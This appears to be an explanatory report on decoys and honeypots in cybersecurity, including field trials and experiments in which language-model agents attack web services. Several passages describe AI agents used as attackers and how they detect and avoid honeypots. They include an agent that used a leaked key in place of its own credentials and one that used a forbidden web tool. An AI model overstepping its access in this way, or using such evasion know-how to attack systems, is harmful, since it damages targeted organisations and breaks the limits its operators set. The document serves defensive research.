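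Both kinds of disguise drew a larger share of attacks to honeypots. The share was slightly higher when the real machines were disguised too, but not significantly higher than when only the honeypots were (p = 0.25). The typical participant in every group broke into 12 or 13 machines, so the disguises changed where people attacked without making them attack less. The groups' final scores did not differ significantly either.

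This is weak evidence about deterrence. Gains and losses were equal and there was almost no cost, so attacking was worthwhile on average only if fewer than half the machines were honeypots. Exactly half were, so a participant who couldn't tell the machines apart had nothing to gain on average. Participants carried on anyway, but they didn't know the share of honeypots and had no other network to attack. The disguise would also be risky for a defender to copy. Because honeypots are usually easy to break into, the researchers made attacks on the disguised real machines succeed 80 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for ordinary real machines. A firm would have to fake these weaknesses without adding real ones.

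### Small errors that give honeypots away

Most free honeypots imitate a network service with simplified software that differs from the real service in small ways. A honeypot may send a message of slightly the wrong length or respond oddly to a request that a real server would reject. Anyone who knows these differences can use them to search the whole internet for honeypots.

In a study that *Rouxii* describes, Vetterl and Clayton identified 7,605 honeypots of nine types, using a single packet for each machine. Owners had not updated 27 per cent of these honeypots in the previous 31 months, so a published clue can remain useful long after a developer has fixed it. Default settings also give honeypots away. Morishita and colleagues, whom Bridges and colleagues cite, wrote 20 descriptions of default responses and found more than 19,000 honeypots. Srinivasa, Pedersen and Vasilomanolakis (2021),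 in *Gotta catch 'em all*, combined several tests to reduce mistakes, scanned 2.9 billion addresses and found 21,855 honeypots.

These scans count only the honeypots they recognise, so they can't show what share they miss. They also mainly cover simple, free honeypots on the public internet, not the decoys a firm might buy for its own network.

Honeypots are common enough in some places to affect an attacker's decision. *Rouxii* cites a count of roughly 150,000 industrial control systems that appear exposed to the internet, about one in five of which are honeypots or otherwise suspicious. With p = 0.2, all the outsiders in the earlier examples should still attack, but checking first could save them some trouble.

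Bridges and colleagues sort the clues into four groups and consider which ones a language model could hide by writing the honeypot's replies.

| Kind of clue | Example | What a language model can do |
|---|---|---|
| Contents and setup | Default files, or several unrelated databases on one small device | Write varied, believable files, but not disguise the machine's network software |
| Behaviour | Replies that arrive too slowly, or a live display that never changes | Vary the wording, but not reproduce realistic timing |
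| Missing functions | A download that appears to succeed but never happens | Report success, but not carry out the action |
| Combinations | A program that weighs many weak clues together | Make fixed patterns less reliable |

Honeypots with language models seem to hold attackers' attention for longer. In a three-week trial that the survey describes, attackers typed an average of 5.83 commands in the best honeypot with a language model, compared with 2.96 in Cowrie, a popular free honeypot without one. In another study, graders found only 52 per cent of GPT-3.5's replies convincing. Current models would surely write better replies, but if a honeypot only simulates a download, the attacker still won't receive the file.

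Bridges and colleagues conclude that AI attackers are the most suitable target for these honeypots. Fooling simple scripts doesn't require such an elaborate deception, and skilled people are likely to see through it. But AI attackers can learn what to look for.

### Giving an AI attacker a list of clues

Rouxii is an attack program in which a language model chooses from a fixed set of probes and decides whether each service is real. *Rouxii* compares two versions of the program. One receives only the probe results, while the other also receives an explanation of known honeypot clues and a rule for judging them. The researchers ran both versions with three open-weight models on 11 arrangements of services, 12 times each. The honeypots were Cowrie, which imitates a remote login service, and two programs that imitate industrial equipment.

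| | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Honeypots correctly identified | 19% | 97% |
| Industrial honeypot services correctly identified | 11% | 97% |
| Real login services mistaken for honeypots | 4.9% | 0.7% |

The clues were present almost every time in both versions, so the models without advice had the evidence but didn't recognise what it meant. One model identified Cowrie in all 48 cases without advice but never identified an industrial honeypot. The researchers attribute the difference to training data, which covers ordinary internet services much better than industrial ones. A stronger model might need less advice.

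The experiment included no real industrial equipment, so an agent that labelled every industrial service a honeypot would have got a perfect score on those services. The 0.7 per cent false-alarm rate comes entirely from login services. The advice also covered the same honeypot programs that the researchers tested, so the experiment shows how badly familiar decoys do against an informed attacker. A decoy with unfamiliar software could do much better.

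Recognising decoys this accurately can undo deterrence. Suppose 80 of 100 machines are decoys. An outsider with a threshold of 0.6 who can't tell them apart should leave. If the outsider's agent recognises 97 per cent of the decoys and wrongly rejects 0.7 per cent of the real machines, it accepts about 2 decoys and 20 real machines. The probability that an accepted machine is a decoy is then about 11 per cent, so the attack is worthwhile again. At the rates without advice, the probability falls only to 77 per cent, and the outsider should still leave.

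The researchers also asked each model what it would do next, with and without a warning that honeypots were present. The warning led models to switch from a planned attack to avoidance in 23 per cent of cases without advice and 40 per cent with it. These are the clearest signs of deterrence in any of the experiments, although the models only stated their next step. The figures combine real services with honeypots, so they can't show how often the warning protected a real service. Some agents also attack traps they have recognised.

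### Skipping suspected decoys to save money

Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots*, built an attacker that makes the attack-or-leave calculation explicitly. It scores each machine as

bV − (1 − b)P

where b is an estimate of how genuine the machine looks, V the severity of its weakness and P a penalty for entering a honeypot. These correspond to 1 − p, G and L. The attacker also lowers a machine's score as it spends money there, which encourages it to abandon a target that is going badly.

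The researchers tested it on 12 real machines and 8 honeypots, using OpenAI's o3-mini, a model from early 2025. Before entering a machine, the attacker checked small details of the machine's network replies, which exposed half of the honeypots without rejecting any real machines. After entering, it checked whether commands had real effects, including whether the machine could send data out. These checks exposed every honeypot it entered and reduced the attacker's average cost per honeypot from $0.50 to $0.04.

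The second check was easier than it would be in practice because the researchers had blocked outgoing connections from the honeypots but allowed them from the real machines. Many firms also restrict outgoing connections from their real servers, so the same check could make an attacker abandon good targets.

With $5 to spend, the full method confirmed an average of 3.66 real machines, compared with 2.33 for an attacker that chose at random. With $1, both averaged 0.33. Avoiding honeypots can't explain much of the gain at $5, because the random attacker spent only $0.20 on them and the full method spent $0.18. Giving up on unpromising machines seems to have mattered more, since the average fell to 0.33 when the researchers removed the part of the score that encouraged it. They ran each condition only three times, so chance may also explain some of the difference.

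Xie and colleagues measured how much honeypots hindered the attacker, but not how much an alarm would. Inside a monitored network, even the first check sends packets to the decoy, and the second comes after a break-in, so a grid could have raised an alarm before either check was complete. A decoy that attackers recognise therefore loses more of its ability to divert and delay them than to detect them, unless they can recognise it without touching it, as TruffleHog does with some fake cloud keys.

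### Secrecy or an announcement

The firm has good reason to keep the details of its decoys secret. The red team that received a decoy product's user guide learned how to avoid its alarms, and Rouxii's advice had a similar effect on AI attackers. If the firm uses free honeypots, it should update them and change their default settings, since anyone can study the software.

Announcing that there are decoys somewhere is less risky. Tularosa testers who were warned this way still wasted effort on decoys. However, the warning may make an intruder harder to detect. If an intruder responds by trying two of the 100 credentials in the earlier example instead of five, the chance of touching a fake falls from 42 to 19 per cent. The firm gains from this only if the intruder also achieves less with two credentials than with five.

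The value of announcing decoys depends on the attacker. It has no effect on scripts, and outsiders with disposable identities have little to fear. Insiders have the most to lose, so a line in the staff handbook could deter them even if the firm has few decoys. However, none of these experiments included insiders. AI attackers, unlike scripts, read warnings and sometimes change their plans in response.

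The firm could also announce decoys without installing any. A bluff can work for a while, as it did on the red team's third visit. But an attacker who ignores it will encounter no decoys, so the firm will get no alarm.

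## Decoys in working organisations: field trials and failures

Researchers have mostly tested decoys on purpose-built networks, or on honeypots with no real firm behind them. Those conditions differ from an engineering firm with twenty busy staff, some old software and nobody whose job is to look after decoys. In 2024 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) set out to learn how decoys perform in working organisations.

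### The British trials

Infosecurity Magazine reported that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, called on British organisations to install decoys on a large scale so that the agency could assess how well they work. UKAuthority lists three questions: whether decoys reveal intruders already inside a network, whether they continue to reveal new ones, and whether attackers behave differently if they know that decoys are in use across the country.

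The agency published its first lessons in December 2025. According to ITPro's *The NCSC touts honeypots and ‘cyber deception’ tactics*, the work involved 121 organisations, 14 commercial providers and 10 product trials, in settings that ranged from cloud accounts to operational technology (the computers that run machinery). Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance* gives five findings:

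- Measures of outcomes are hard to produce and need more development. Without good data and context, decoys generate noise.
- Vendors use terms inconsistently, so buyers struggle to understand what is on offer.
- Organisations want impartial advice, real case studies and reassurance that the tools are safe, and can't easily find them.
- Badly configured decoys may miss attacks, create a false sense of security or even let intruders in. They need constant tuning.
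- About 90 per cent of organisations prefer not to advertise that they use decoys.

The NCSC still concluded that there was "a compelling case" for using more decoys. It argued that attackers who explore fake systems and doubt their access lose time and are more likely to get caught, which would make Britain a harder target. It also found that decoys can give defenders some visibility into old or unusual systems. That seems useful, since a factory controller from the 1990s may not be able to run modern security software but can have a decoy beside it.

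The findings are weak evidence that decoys work. Neither ITPro nor Infosecurity Magazine reports how many intrusions the decoys revealed, how many they missed or how quickly the alarms came. Most participants thought decoys could be valuable, particularly for detecting new kinds of attack, but they had agreed to take part and were working with companies that sell decoys. The question about attackers' behaviour also seems to be unanswered. The NCSC cites research suggesting that attackers lose confidence when they expect decoys, but a trial in which nine in ten organisations want secrecy is poorly suited to testing that.

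The agency wants to go far beyond these trials, with at least 5,000 decoys on the British internet, 20,000 inside organisations' networks, 200,000 in cloud accounts and two million honeytokens. Divided among 121 organisations, the honeytokens would come to more than 16,000 each. In 2026 ITPro's *How to use cyber deception in your security strategy* described the trial as ongoing, with the vendor Tracebit as a partner. The article gives practitioners' advice on running decoys but no measurements from the trial.

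### How decoys fail in daily use

A working decoy is silent on most days, and so is a broken one. This makes failures easy to overlook.

The simplest failure is an alarm that nobody acts on. Michael Clark of Sysdig told ITPro that decoys only work for organisations that are ready to monitor them and respond. Suppose an intruder has a 42 per cent chance of touching one of the engineering firm's fake credentials, as in the earlier example, and someone has to act within minutes to prevent a theft. If staff read alerts only during a 40-hour working week, they cover 24 per cent of the week. An intruder who arrives at a random time then has about a 10 per cent chance of setting off an alarm that someone reads in time. Planting ten more fakes would raise this to 15 per cent, while putting someone on call around the clock would raise it to 42 per cent. Alarms can also go unanswered because there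 are too many of them, as with the fake key on GitHub whose alerts Pack switched off.

Decoys also become less convincing as the systems around them change. If the firm renames its servers or moves to another cloud provider, backup-02 and the old fake keys start to look out of place. If 5 per cent of the decoys that still matched their surroundings stopped doing so each month, 54 per cent (0.95¹²) would still match after a year without upkeep. Vetterl and Clayton found many out-of-date honeypots on the internet, which suggests that neglect is common.

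The alarm can also break, as it did in Cymmetria's test. For example, the office manager may leave and the firm may close the email address that receives the alerts. To catch such failures, someone can touch each decoy on a schedule and check that the alarm arrives. A decoy that breaks at a random time goes unnoticed for an average of six months with yearly checks, or about two weeks with monthly checks.

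Legitimate staff and programs cause the opposite problem, false alarms. Andy Smith, Tracebit's chief executive, warned in the same ITPro article that a company's own automated systems can set off decoys unless someone tunes them. If a backup program opens 500 decoy files every night, it raises 500 false alarms, and an intruder who opens one of those files adds only one more alarm. Smith advises companies to at least tell their teams that decoys exist, as Grafana Labs did.

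A decoy can also give an intruder a way in. Smith points out that decoys use real resources, so those set up carelessly can add the weaknesses they were supposed to guard against. Suppose the engineering firm creates a fake administrator account with no rights and leaves its password in a text file as bait. A year later, someone gives new rights to every account in the administrators' group, forgetting that one is a decoy. Anyone who finds the file now has a working administrator login. The NCSC's warning about openings for attackers covers mistakes like this, but neither ITPro nor Infosecurity Magazine describes a case, so it's hard to know how often they happen. A cloud key from Thinkst avoids this mistake because the fake user belongs to Thinkst's account, where the firm's staff can't give it any rights.

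False confidence is harder to fix with a checklist. Suppose the firm thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that an intruder is in its network, and its decoys would catch 42 per cent of intruders. If no alarm has gone off, the chance that an intruder is there anyway is

0.1 × 0.58 / (0.1 × 0.58 + 0.9)

or about 6 per cent. Silence has reduced the risk by less than half. If the decoys are broken, the chance is still 10 per cent, although the firm sees exactly the same silence. A manager who takes a quiet console as a reason to postpone patching the payroll server has probably made the firm less safe. Clark therefore recommends decoys to organisations with mature security programmes, in addition to ordinary work such as finding and fixing weaknesses.

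### A dispute over stolen data

A convincing decoy can also cause trouble in public. In early January 2026, a criminal group calling itself Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters claimed on Telegram to have full access to the systems of Resecurity, an American security company. SiliconANGLE's *Resecurity denies ShinyHunters breach claim, says attackers hit synthetic honeypot* (2026) reports that the group also claimed to have taken employee records, internal chats and client lists. Resecurity replied that the group had broken into a honeypot.

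Resecurity had already described this honeypot on 24 December in *Synthetic Data*. On 21 November, its staff noticed someone probing the company's public services and set up a fake account for the intruder to find. The account led to an isolated application with more than 28,000 consumer records and 190,000 payment records. The honeypot also had a chat server with old messages from 2023. Between 12 and 24 December, the intruder sent over 188,000 requests trying to copy the data. The intruder hid behind proxies, computers that relay traffic, but these sometimes failed and exposed real network addresses, which Resecurity passed to the police.

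The evidence favours Resecurity. It published its account more than a week before the group's announcement, so it didn't invent the honeypot as an excuse. Resecurity says the group's screenshots show the decoy systems, and SecurityWeek's *Researchers Trap Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters in Honeypot* reports that the group later removed its post. The news site DataBreaches.Net found no evidence for the attackers' claim that the data was real (*Threat actors insisted that Resecurity's honeypot was real data*). An outsider can't rule out that the group also took something else, but a group trying to embarrass a security company would have had good reason to publish any real client files it had.

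The intruders' identity is less clear. Resecurity linked them to ShinyHunters, an established criminal group, but a ShinyHunters spokesperson denied involvement, according to Techzine's *Resecurity lures attackers into honeypot after hack claim*.

Resecurity mixed generated records with data from earlier breaches, which it says may include personal information, because a skilled attacker might check whether the records were genuine. This doesn't fit the claim, which SiliconANGLE attributes to the company, that the stolen data was entirely synthetic. People whose details had already leaked may therefore have had them copied again, this time from a security company's trap. Resecurity advises others to consult a lawyer before trying this. The engineering firm could avoid the problem by inventing its clients, though the decoy would be somewhat less realistic.

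The 188,000 requests come to about ten a minute, which a script can send unattended, so they took the intruder little effort. Resecurity's main gain was information about the intruder. A firm that wants to do the same should prepare for a later dispute over whether the stolen files were real, for example by giving its lawyer hashes of all the decoy files before anyone attacks. If an intruder then publishes one of the files, the firm can prove that it was a decoy.

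### Why the market stayed small

Companies have sold deception products for years, but most organisations have not bought them. Zeltser, who calls himself a fan of the technology, attributes this to security teams' limited attention. Decoys are optional, so teams first do the work that rules and contracts require.

Analysts who advise corporate buyers were lukewarm for much the same reason. In 2018 Josh Zelonis of the research firm Forrester said that enterprises saw decoys as one more thing on the network to deal with. A year later, Augusto Barros of its rival Gartner told buyers to check vendors' claims about how many hours of work the products need. In 2021 the analyst Mike Privette warned that decoys wouldn't help an organisation that was bad at the basics. Some in the industry doubted the idea itself. Dimitri Chichlo of the security vendor BforeAI told Assured Intelligence (2024) that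 it would be more interesting to invest in technology that disrupts attacks long before they reach their target.

Larger companies bought four of the five vendors that Privette listed as the top ones to consider. Zscaler agreed to buy Smokescreen shortly before the list appeared, and the other three sales followed in 2022.

| Vendor | Buyer | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Smokescreen | Zscaler | 2021 (agreed) |
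| TrapX | Commvault | 2022 |
| Attivo | SentinelOne | 2022 |
| Illusive | Proofpoint | 2022 |

Forrester's David Holmes wrote in 2022 that deception technology had never achieved "escape velocity" on its own. Weak sales don't show that the products failed to catch intruders. Some of the acquirers' identity and data-protection products now include decoys, so more organisations may have them than the small number of specialist vendors suggests. The lack of outcome data that the NCSC found probably kept the market small. Insurers have little reason to require decoys without figures showing that they reduce losses, and without such a requirement few firms install decoys and produce those figures.

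Interest in decoys revived in 2026, largely because of AI. Zeltser argues that AI now finds software flaws faster than organisations can patch them, so defenders need ways to detect intruders who got in through unpatched flaws. Gartner had already become more favourable in 2025, when it named advanced deception among the measures that could stop AI-assisted attackers without waiting for a human response. The US Army is developing decoys that would make such attackers use up their tokens on unimportant parts of a network. Investors put $20 million into Tracebit in March 2026, and CISA published its guidance in September.

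This shows that more people want decoys to work better than they did in 2018, but not that they do. Zeltser doubts that decoys will become standard this time either, because AI also gives security teams more urgent problems. He suggests adding them to projects that already have a team's attention, such as a clean-up of stored passwords or the introduction of AI agents.

### The case for a few cheap tokens

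Advocates of honeytokens reply that most of these complaints are about grids and elaborate honeypots. A text file with a fake key needs no server, operating system or invented employees. Rik Ferguson of Forescout, a security company, told ITPro that organisations should start with a few canary tokens where an intruder would naturally browse, such as shared drives, old project folders and collections of network diagrams. Each alert should go where staff will see it and show which token went off, where it was and who touched it.

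This is a good answer to the complaint about upkeep, and even Zeltser, in his gloomy history, makes an exception for cheap, low-effort decoys. Someone still has to read the alerts. Clark notes that honeytokens, like real passwords, need tracking and regular replacement, and TruffleHog can recognise many of the free cloud keys. Ferguson also recommends alerts for bulk downloads and sudden mass deletions in a few important locations. Those alerts involve no decoys and could catch an intruder who takes real files without touching a token.

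### What a convincing trial would measure

According to *Beyond Guesswork* (Kahlhofer and Krieger, 2026), methods for measuring whether deception works are underdeveloped. Measurement is difficult partly because serious intrusions are rare. If each of 121 organisations in a trial had a 10 per cent chance of a serious intrusion in a year, about 12 would have one. If decoys raised the share of intrusions that organisations detect from 40 to 60 per cent, a trial would need roughly 95 intrusions with decoys and 95 without to have an 80 per cent chance of showing the increase at the usual significance level.

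Red teams can supply the missing intrusions. If they tested each of the 121 organisations once, with decoys in a random half, the trial could reliably show a rise from about 37 to 63 per cent. The comparison group could get decoys later. The NCSC can't install two million honeytokens at once, so it could install them in a random order and compare organisations that have their tokens with those still waiting.

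Red-team tests also show how many attacks the decoys missed. For real intrusions, researchers would have to estimate this number. Suppose decoys detect 12 intrusions and other security tools detect 15, including 6 that the decoys also found. The decoys therefore found 40 per cent of the intrusions detected by the other tools. If they found the same share of all intrusions, there were 30 in total, and 9 went undetected. The 40 per cent figure is probably too high, because intruders careless enough to trigger the other tools are also likely to trigger decoys, while careful ones are likely to avoid both.

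Average time to detection can also mislead if it leaves out intruders who went undetected. Suppose decoys reveal four of ten intruders within a day, and the other six are still undetected when the trial ends after 90 days. A vendor could truthfully report an average detection time of under a day for the intruders it caught. The median for all ten is more than 90 days, which is a much better guide to what a customer should expect.

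The trial should also record staff hours, including the time spent on false alarms, because they decide whether a modest benefit is worth having. The yearly value of a set of decoys is roughly

r·Δ·S − C

where r is the number of intrusions a year, Δ the extra share that the firm catches in time because of the decoys, S the money saved by catching one and C the yearly cost. Suppose the engineering firm expects one intrusion in ten years and would save £200,000 by catching it early. A few honeytokens that add 10 percentage points to the share caught are worth £2,000 a year, and two hours of work a month at £40 an hour cost £960. A grid that adds 30 points is worth £6,000, but ten hours of work a week cost £20,800 before any licence fee. The grid would pay for itself only if catching an intruder early saved the firm about £690,000.

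## AI agents as attackers: do decoys catch or divert them?

The Tularosa testers had one day each and typed their own commands, so any time they spent on a decoy left them less time to attack real machines. An AI attacker doesn't tire, and its operator can start more copies of it. *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks* (Chee, 2026) reports that one person used AI to breach a company's network in under ten hours. According to the security firm Palo Alto Networks, the same attack would have taken several people about two weeks.

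AI attackers also adapt. A worm such as Code Red repeats the same steps on every machine, so defenders who learn to recognise those steps can stop it everywhere. In a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) expect agents to vary their steps, which would make such patterns harder to find. This variation favours decoys, because a decoy raises an alarm however the intruder reached it.

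It is harder to predict whether an agent will touch a decoy at all. An agent reads everything a server sends back, so it should notice more bait than a person would. But it may go straight for its goal and never need to try a fake key.

### Bait that models recognise and take

The security vendor Horizon3.ai gave the Honeyquest questionnaire to 21 language models. Its white paper *Hacking the Hackers* (2026) summarises *Honeyquest for LLMs*, the study by Prinos, Brush and Denton, so the two count as one piece of evidence. The models marked traps for attack in 78.5 per cent of cases, compared with 37 per cent for the 47 people in the original study. Even the most cautious model did so 61 per cent of the time. The models fell for obvious bait, such as fake passwords and keys, 83 to 100 per cent of the time, whereas people often recognised it.

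Many models named a trap in their written reasoning and then attacked it. When a model had voiced suspicion, it still fell for the trap 73 per cent of the time, almost as often as models did overall. That figure may include cases where a model recognised one trap and unknowingly attacked another. In one of the white paper's examples, Kimi K2.5 identified two lines of a server's reply as bait and then attacked a third line, which was also a trap.

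The models also found more of the real weaknesses than people did, 77.6 per cent against 44 per cent. They marked traps and real weaknesses at almost the same rate, so they may have marked everything that looked interesting, which carried no penalty. That would also explain why a trap beside a real weakness had no statistically significant effect on the models, though it had reduced people's attacks on the weakness by 22 per cent.

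hrbrmstr (2026), in *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers*, points out that each model answered in a single turn, without tools or memory. An agent in a real attack tries something, sees the result and changes its plan. The commentary also notes a conflict with a study by Tracebit, which let ten models attack a live cloud account containing its decoys. Telling the models that decoys might be present sharply reduced their success, whereas in the questionnaire a model's own suspicion made little difference. A warning at the start may affect an agent's whole plan, while a passing suspicion about one line may not, but nobody has tested this explanation. Specific advice can have a large effect too, as *Rouxii* found when it raised agents' recognition of honeypots from 19 to 97 per cent.

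Horizon3.ai's chief executive, Snehal Antani, told reporters that well-placed decoys and a fast response could make AI attackers "completely obsolete". The questionnaire can't support that claim, because none of the models attacked anything. Chee reports that Antani also expects capable attackers to recognise some decoys, and that he recommends patching and access limits alongside them.

### Decoys beside an open door

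In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) gave agents a working target, a small web service that held invented records and released them to any program with the right key. A debugging page on the service displayed the real key by mistake. Ghifiardi added two decoys alongside this leak: a backup file containing a fake key and an old internal service listed in the site's documentation. In a second version, the internal service also returned endless pages of results.

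The attacker was a model with 9.7 billion parameters, small enough to run on a single computer. In both versions, it read the real key on the debugging page and exported the records within six requests, in about a minute. It never requested a decoy. Its only failure came in a session without decoys, where it found the key but tried the wrong addresses until time ran out.

The two sessions with decoys used the same random seed and exactly the same number of tokens, 8,030, so they probably followed the same sequence of steps and count as little more than one observation. That is still enough to show that an agent can pass over a decoy when something better is available.

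*AgentTrap* (Wang, Yu and Sun, 2026) tested this kind of arrangement on a larger scale. The web application had a page open to SQL injection, an attack in which a visitor enters database commands in an ordinary field. It also had a decoy page, where a language model generated the replies. If an agent kept probing the decoy, the replies became more promising and eventually included a request for an API key. The agent would have to take this key, which gives access to its operator's paid AI service, from its own computer.

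The researchers tested eight attack agents, each with two models, and ran every combination three times per defence. The agents broke into the real page in 46 of 48 runs (95.8 per cent) without a defence, 44 with a fixed decoy and 38 (79.2 per cent) with AgentTrap. AgentTrap also captured the operator's key in 9 runs.

Most of the drop in successful attacks came from two agents running on a small model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, whose successes fell from five in six runs to none. In the other 42 runs, successes fell only from 41 to 38. Two agents running on Claude models broke in every time, with or without AgentTrap, because the models recognised the request for a key as an attempt to steal it. The real page was as easy to attack as before once an agent had recognised the decoy.

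### A decoy in place of the leak

Ghifiardi then put the decoy where the leak had been. A model with 4 billion parameters attacked the service 20 times under each of three conditions.

| Condition | What the debugging page showed | Sessions with data stolen | Sessions in which the decoy exposed the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | The real key | 20 of 20 | 0 |
| Hardened | An error, because the page was gone | 0 of 20 | 0 |
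| Hardened, with a decoy | A fake key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

When an agent used the fake key, the service refused all its requests for 15 minutes. This happened in every session but one, in which the agent read the page but then tried a key that the service didn't recognise.

The hardened condition, in the middle row, shows that removing the real key was enough to prevent all 20 thefts. The decoy added an alarm and the identity of the attacker, which a page that returns an error can't provide. Without the hardened condition, the decoy would seem to have prevented the thefts. Most of the experiments with human attackers, and those on AgentTrap and Mantis, have no such comparison, so they can't show whether fixing the weakness would have worked as well.

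Ghifiardi concludes that fixing real weaknesses is what prevents attacks. The experiment's design made that result almost certain, because the service had only one weakness, and once it was fixed, a decoy had nothing left to prevent. A company usually has other weaknesses it doesn't know about. If an intruder at the engineering firm tries a fake key at ten o'clock and would have found an unpatched server at eleven, shutting the intruder out at ten prevents a theft through a server that hardening had missed.

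In a separate test, Ghifiardi gave a simulated attacker a valid token for the service, so hardening couldn't have kept it out, and had it log in to a free honeypot nearby. The service refused the token within 303 milliseconds of the start of that login, while another client completed all 100 of its requests. This was much faster than the alerts from free cloud keys, but the attacker was a script in a tiny test network where every client had a known address.

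Ghifiardi used only one model and one target in the 60 sessions, and told the agent where to look for the key and where to export the records. A stronger agent might have been suspicious of a key displayed on a debugging page. With only 20 sessions per defence, the true rate of theft under either could be as high as 16 per cent.

### The honest agent that took the bait

Ghifiardi also ran groups of agents against the service, each including one agent with a legitimate reason to use it. In one run, the legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions but read the debugging page anyway, used the "leaked" key instead of its own, and was locked out. In another run, the legitimate agent saw the fake key but didn't use it. In a third, the legitimate agent ran out of time.

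Three runs are too few to estimate a rate, but even a low rate would matter. In the earlier example of a million sessions, honeytokens caught 42 attacks and one honest visitor. If AI agents made up 1 per cent of the honest sessions and one in 20 of them tried a fake key, there would be about 500 more false alarms, and the share of alarms that are real would fall from 98 per cent to about 8 per cent.

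Ghifiardi therefore recommends treating the use of bait as strong but not conclusive evidence, and choosing a response that is easy to reverse, such as the 15-minute lockout. However, an attacker with many agents can continue after a few are locked out. In another group run, the service shut out three attacking agents between 39 and 59 seconds after showing them the bait, but the rest of the group kept their access.

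### Decoys that grow as the agent explores

The fake key worked because it was where the agent had to look. A defender who doesn't know where the weakness is can't put a decoy there, and has to make decoys attractive enough to draw the agent away from it. *AgentSnare* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether decoys can do this on 15 web applications from CVE-Bench, a collection of programs with real, published flaws. Four attacker models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, each made three attempts at each application.

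Without a defence, the models broke into an application in 29 of the 60 pairings. The researchers then planted 13 fixed decoys together, based on earlier work that included the false clues and model-specific traps of Ayzenshteyn and colleagues. The models still succeeded in 29. Records of the attacks show why:

- The agents ignored six of the decoys, which had nothing to do with what they were trying at the time.
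- They gave up on five, such as fake login details, after one or two checks.
- They passed over the other two because they already had an attack that was working.

This is a poor result for diversion but less so for detection, since checking a fake login is enough to set off an alarm. The researchers measured only whether the fixed decoys protected the applications.

AgentSnare, the researchers' own system, builds its decoy during the attack.

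1. Hints in the application's pages and replies point to a maintenance login.
2. The login leads to a fake computer, separate from the real application.
3. When the agent opens a file that doesn't exist yet, a small language model writes one that fits what the agent seems to want, such as a settings file with a database password.
4. Another program checks the new file against everything the agent has already seen and records its contents. If the file mentions a database, the agent can later find that database and log in to it.

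To train the small model, Wang and colleagues simulated attacks. At each step, a larger model wrote several possible decoys and a simulated attacker reacted to each. They kept the decoy that best kept the attacker engaged, and trained the small model on nearly 25,000 of these choices.

None of the 60 pairings ended in a real break-in when AgentSnare was running. There were 19 break-ins with Cowrie, the free honeypot, behind the same hints, and 13 with another honeypot that used a language model. AgentSnare absorbed about half of the agents' actions, but that alone would only double the time an attack takes, which seems too little to explain a fall from 29 break-ins to zero. Another possible reason is that many agents apparently believed they had already succeeded, since 648 of their 724 reports that a task was complete rested on evidence from the decoy.

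The researchers also tested AgentSnare against GPT-5.4 running in Rouxii, which looks for honeypots. With the decoy in place, the agent broke into none of the 15 applications, but it had broken into only three when they were undefended, so the decoy had little to prevent. Decoy evidence was the basis for 78 per cent of the agent's reports, compared with 96.5 per cent for the same model without Rouxii. The paper includes newer models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 only in a comparison of what it would cost to run the decoy on them.

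AgentTrap and AgentSnare both left the real weakness open, but AgentTrap reduced break-ins only slightly, while AgentSnare eliminated them. This may be partly because the real weakness was easier to find in AgentTrap's test. Agents broke into its page in nearly every undefended run, while in half of the CVE-Bench pairings the attacker failed even with three attempts. That can't fully explain the difference, because Claude Opus 4.6 broke into 13 of the 15 applications without AgentSnare and none with it. It probably also matters whether the decoy stays consistent under repeated checks. In a smaller test of AgentSnare with another attacker, a stronger language model without the record-keeping program left 4 of 15 applications open to attack, and adding the program reduced this to 1.

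### Moving the attacker to a copy

Both systems protect the application only as long as the agent chooses the decoy. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) removes that choice by moving the attacker to a copy of the application.

1. Before the application goes live, a language model reads its code and lists up to ten places where an attack is likely. A second one plans fake pages, hints and credentials.
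2. A router, which passes visitors' requests to the application, starts by treating every visitor as normal. Database commands in a form field, or a burst of requests for missing pages, make the visitor a suspect. A suspect's requests still go to the real application.
3. The router confirms the visitor as an attacker if the visitor uses a fake credential, opens a decoy or attacks one of the predicted places.
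4. From that request on, the router sends everything from the visitor to the copy, which has its own storage and a fake secret.

The attackers were Claude Opus 4.8 and ARTEX, the attack program that NebuSec's honeypots target. ARTEX ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Both attackers were instructed to be sceptical of conveniently placed shortcuts, with and without the defence. The table shows the number of tasks in which each attacker succeeded.

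| Attacker and tasks | Real application, no defence | Real application, with the router | Copy only, with the router |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, 40 tasks | 26 | 5 | Not recorded |
| ARTEX, the same 40 tasks | 20 | 0 | 14 |
| ARTEX, 20 new tasks | 15 | 0 | 12 |

The zero in the second row comes from 31 valid runs. The researchers excluded seven runs in which ARTEX used a forbidden web tool, and they couldn't set up two others. The fairest comparison covers the 30 tasks that had valid runs both with and without the defence. ARTEX compromised 15 of them without the defence and none with it. With the defence on, it often still found and exploited real flaws, but in the copy.

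Until the router confirms a visitor, everything the visitor sends reaches the real application, which is the main remaining danger. Four of Opus 4.8's five successes were working attacks on the real application, and in the fifth the real secret reached the model before the router had confirmed the model. On the original tasks, the router confirmed ARTEX after a median of six requests and 27 seconds. In two of the 31 runs, requests containing attack code reached the real application before confirmation, but the attacks failed. In another run, ARTEX sent 31,409 requests before confirmation, all to an upload address that didn't exist.

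The planning model included the flawed part of the application in its plans for only 22 of 39 applications. ARTEX had no prior information about its target, so it tried many things, and its attempts elsewhere gave it away. An attacker who already knows of a flaw in one of the other 17 applications could do the damage with a single request to the right place, which might trigger nothing more than suspicion.

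A router that confirms attackers this reliably could also block them. Roh and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test this, so their experiment lacks the kind of comparison that Ghifiardi's hardened condition provided. The copy likely has one advantage over blocking. A blocked attacker knows at once that something is wrong and can return under another address, whereas an attacker on the copy may carry on and reveal a flaw that the defender needs to patch.

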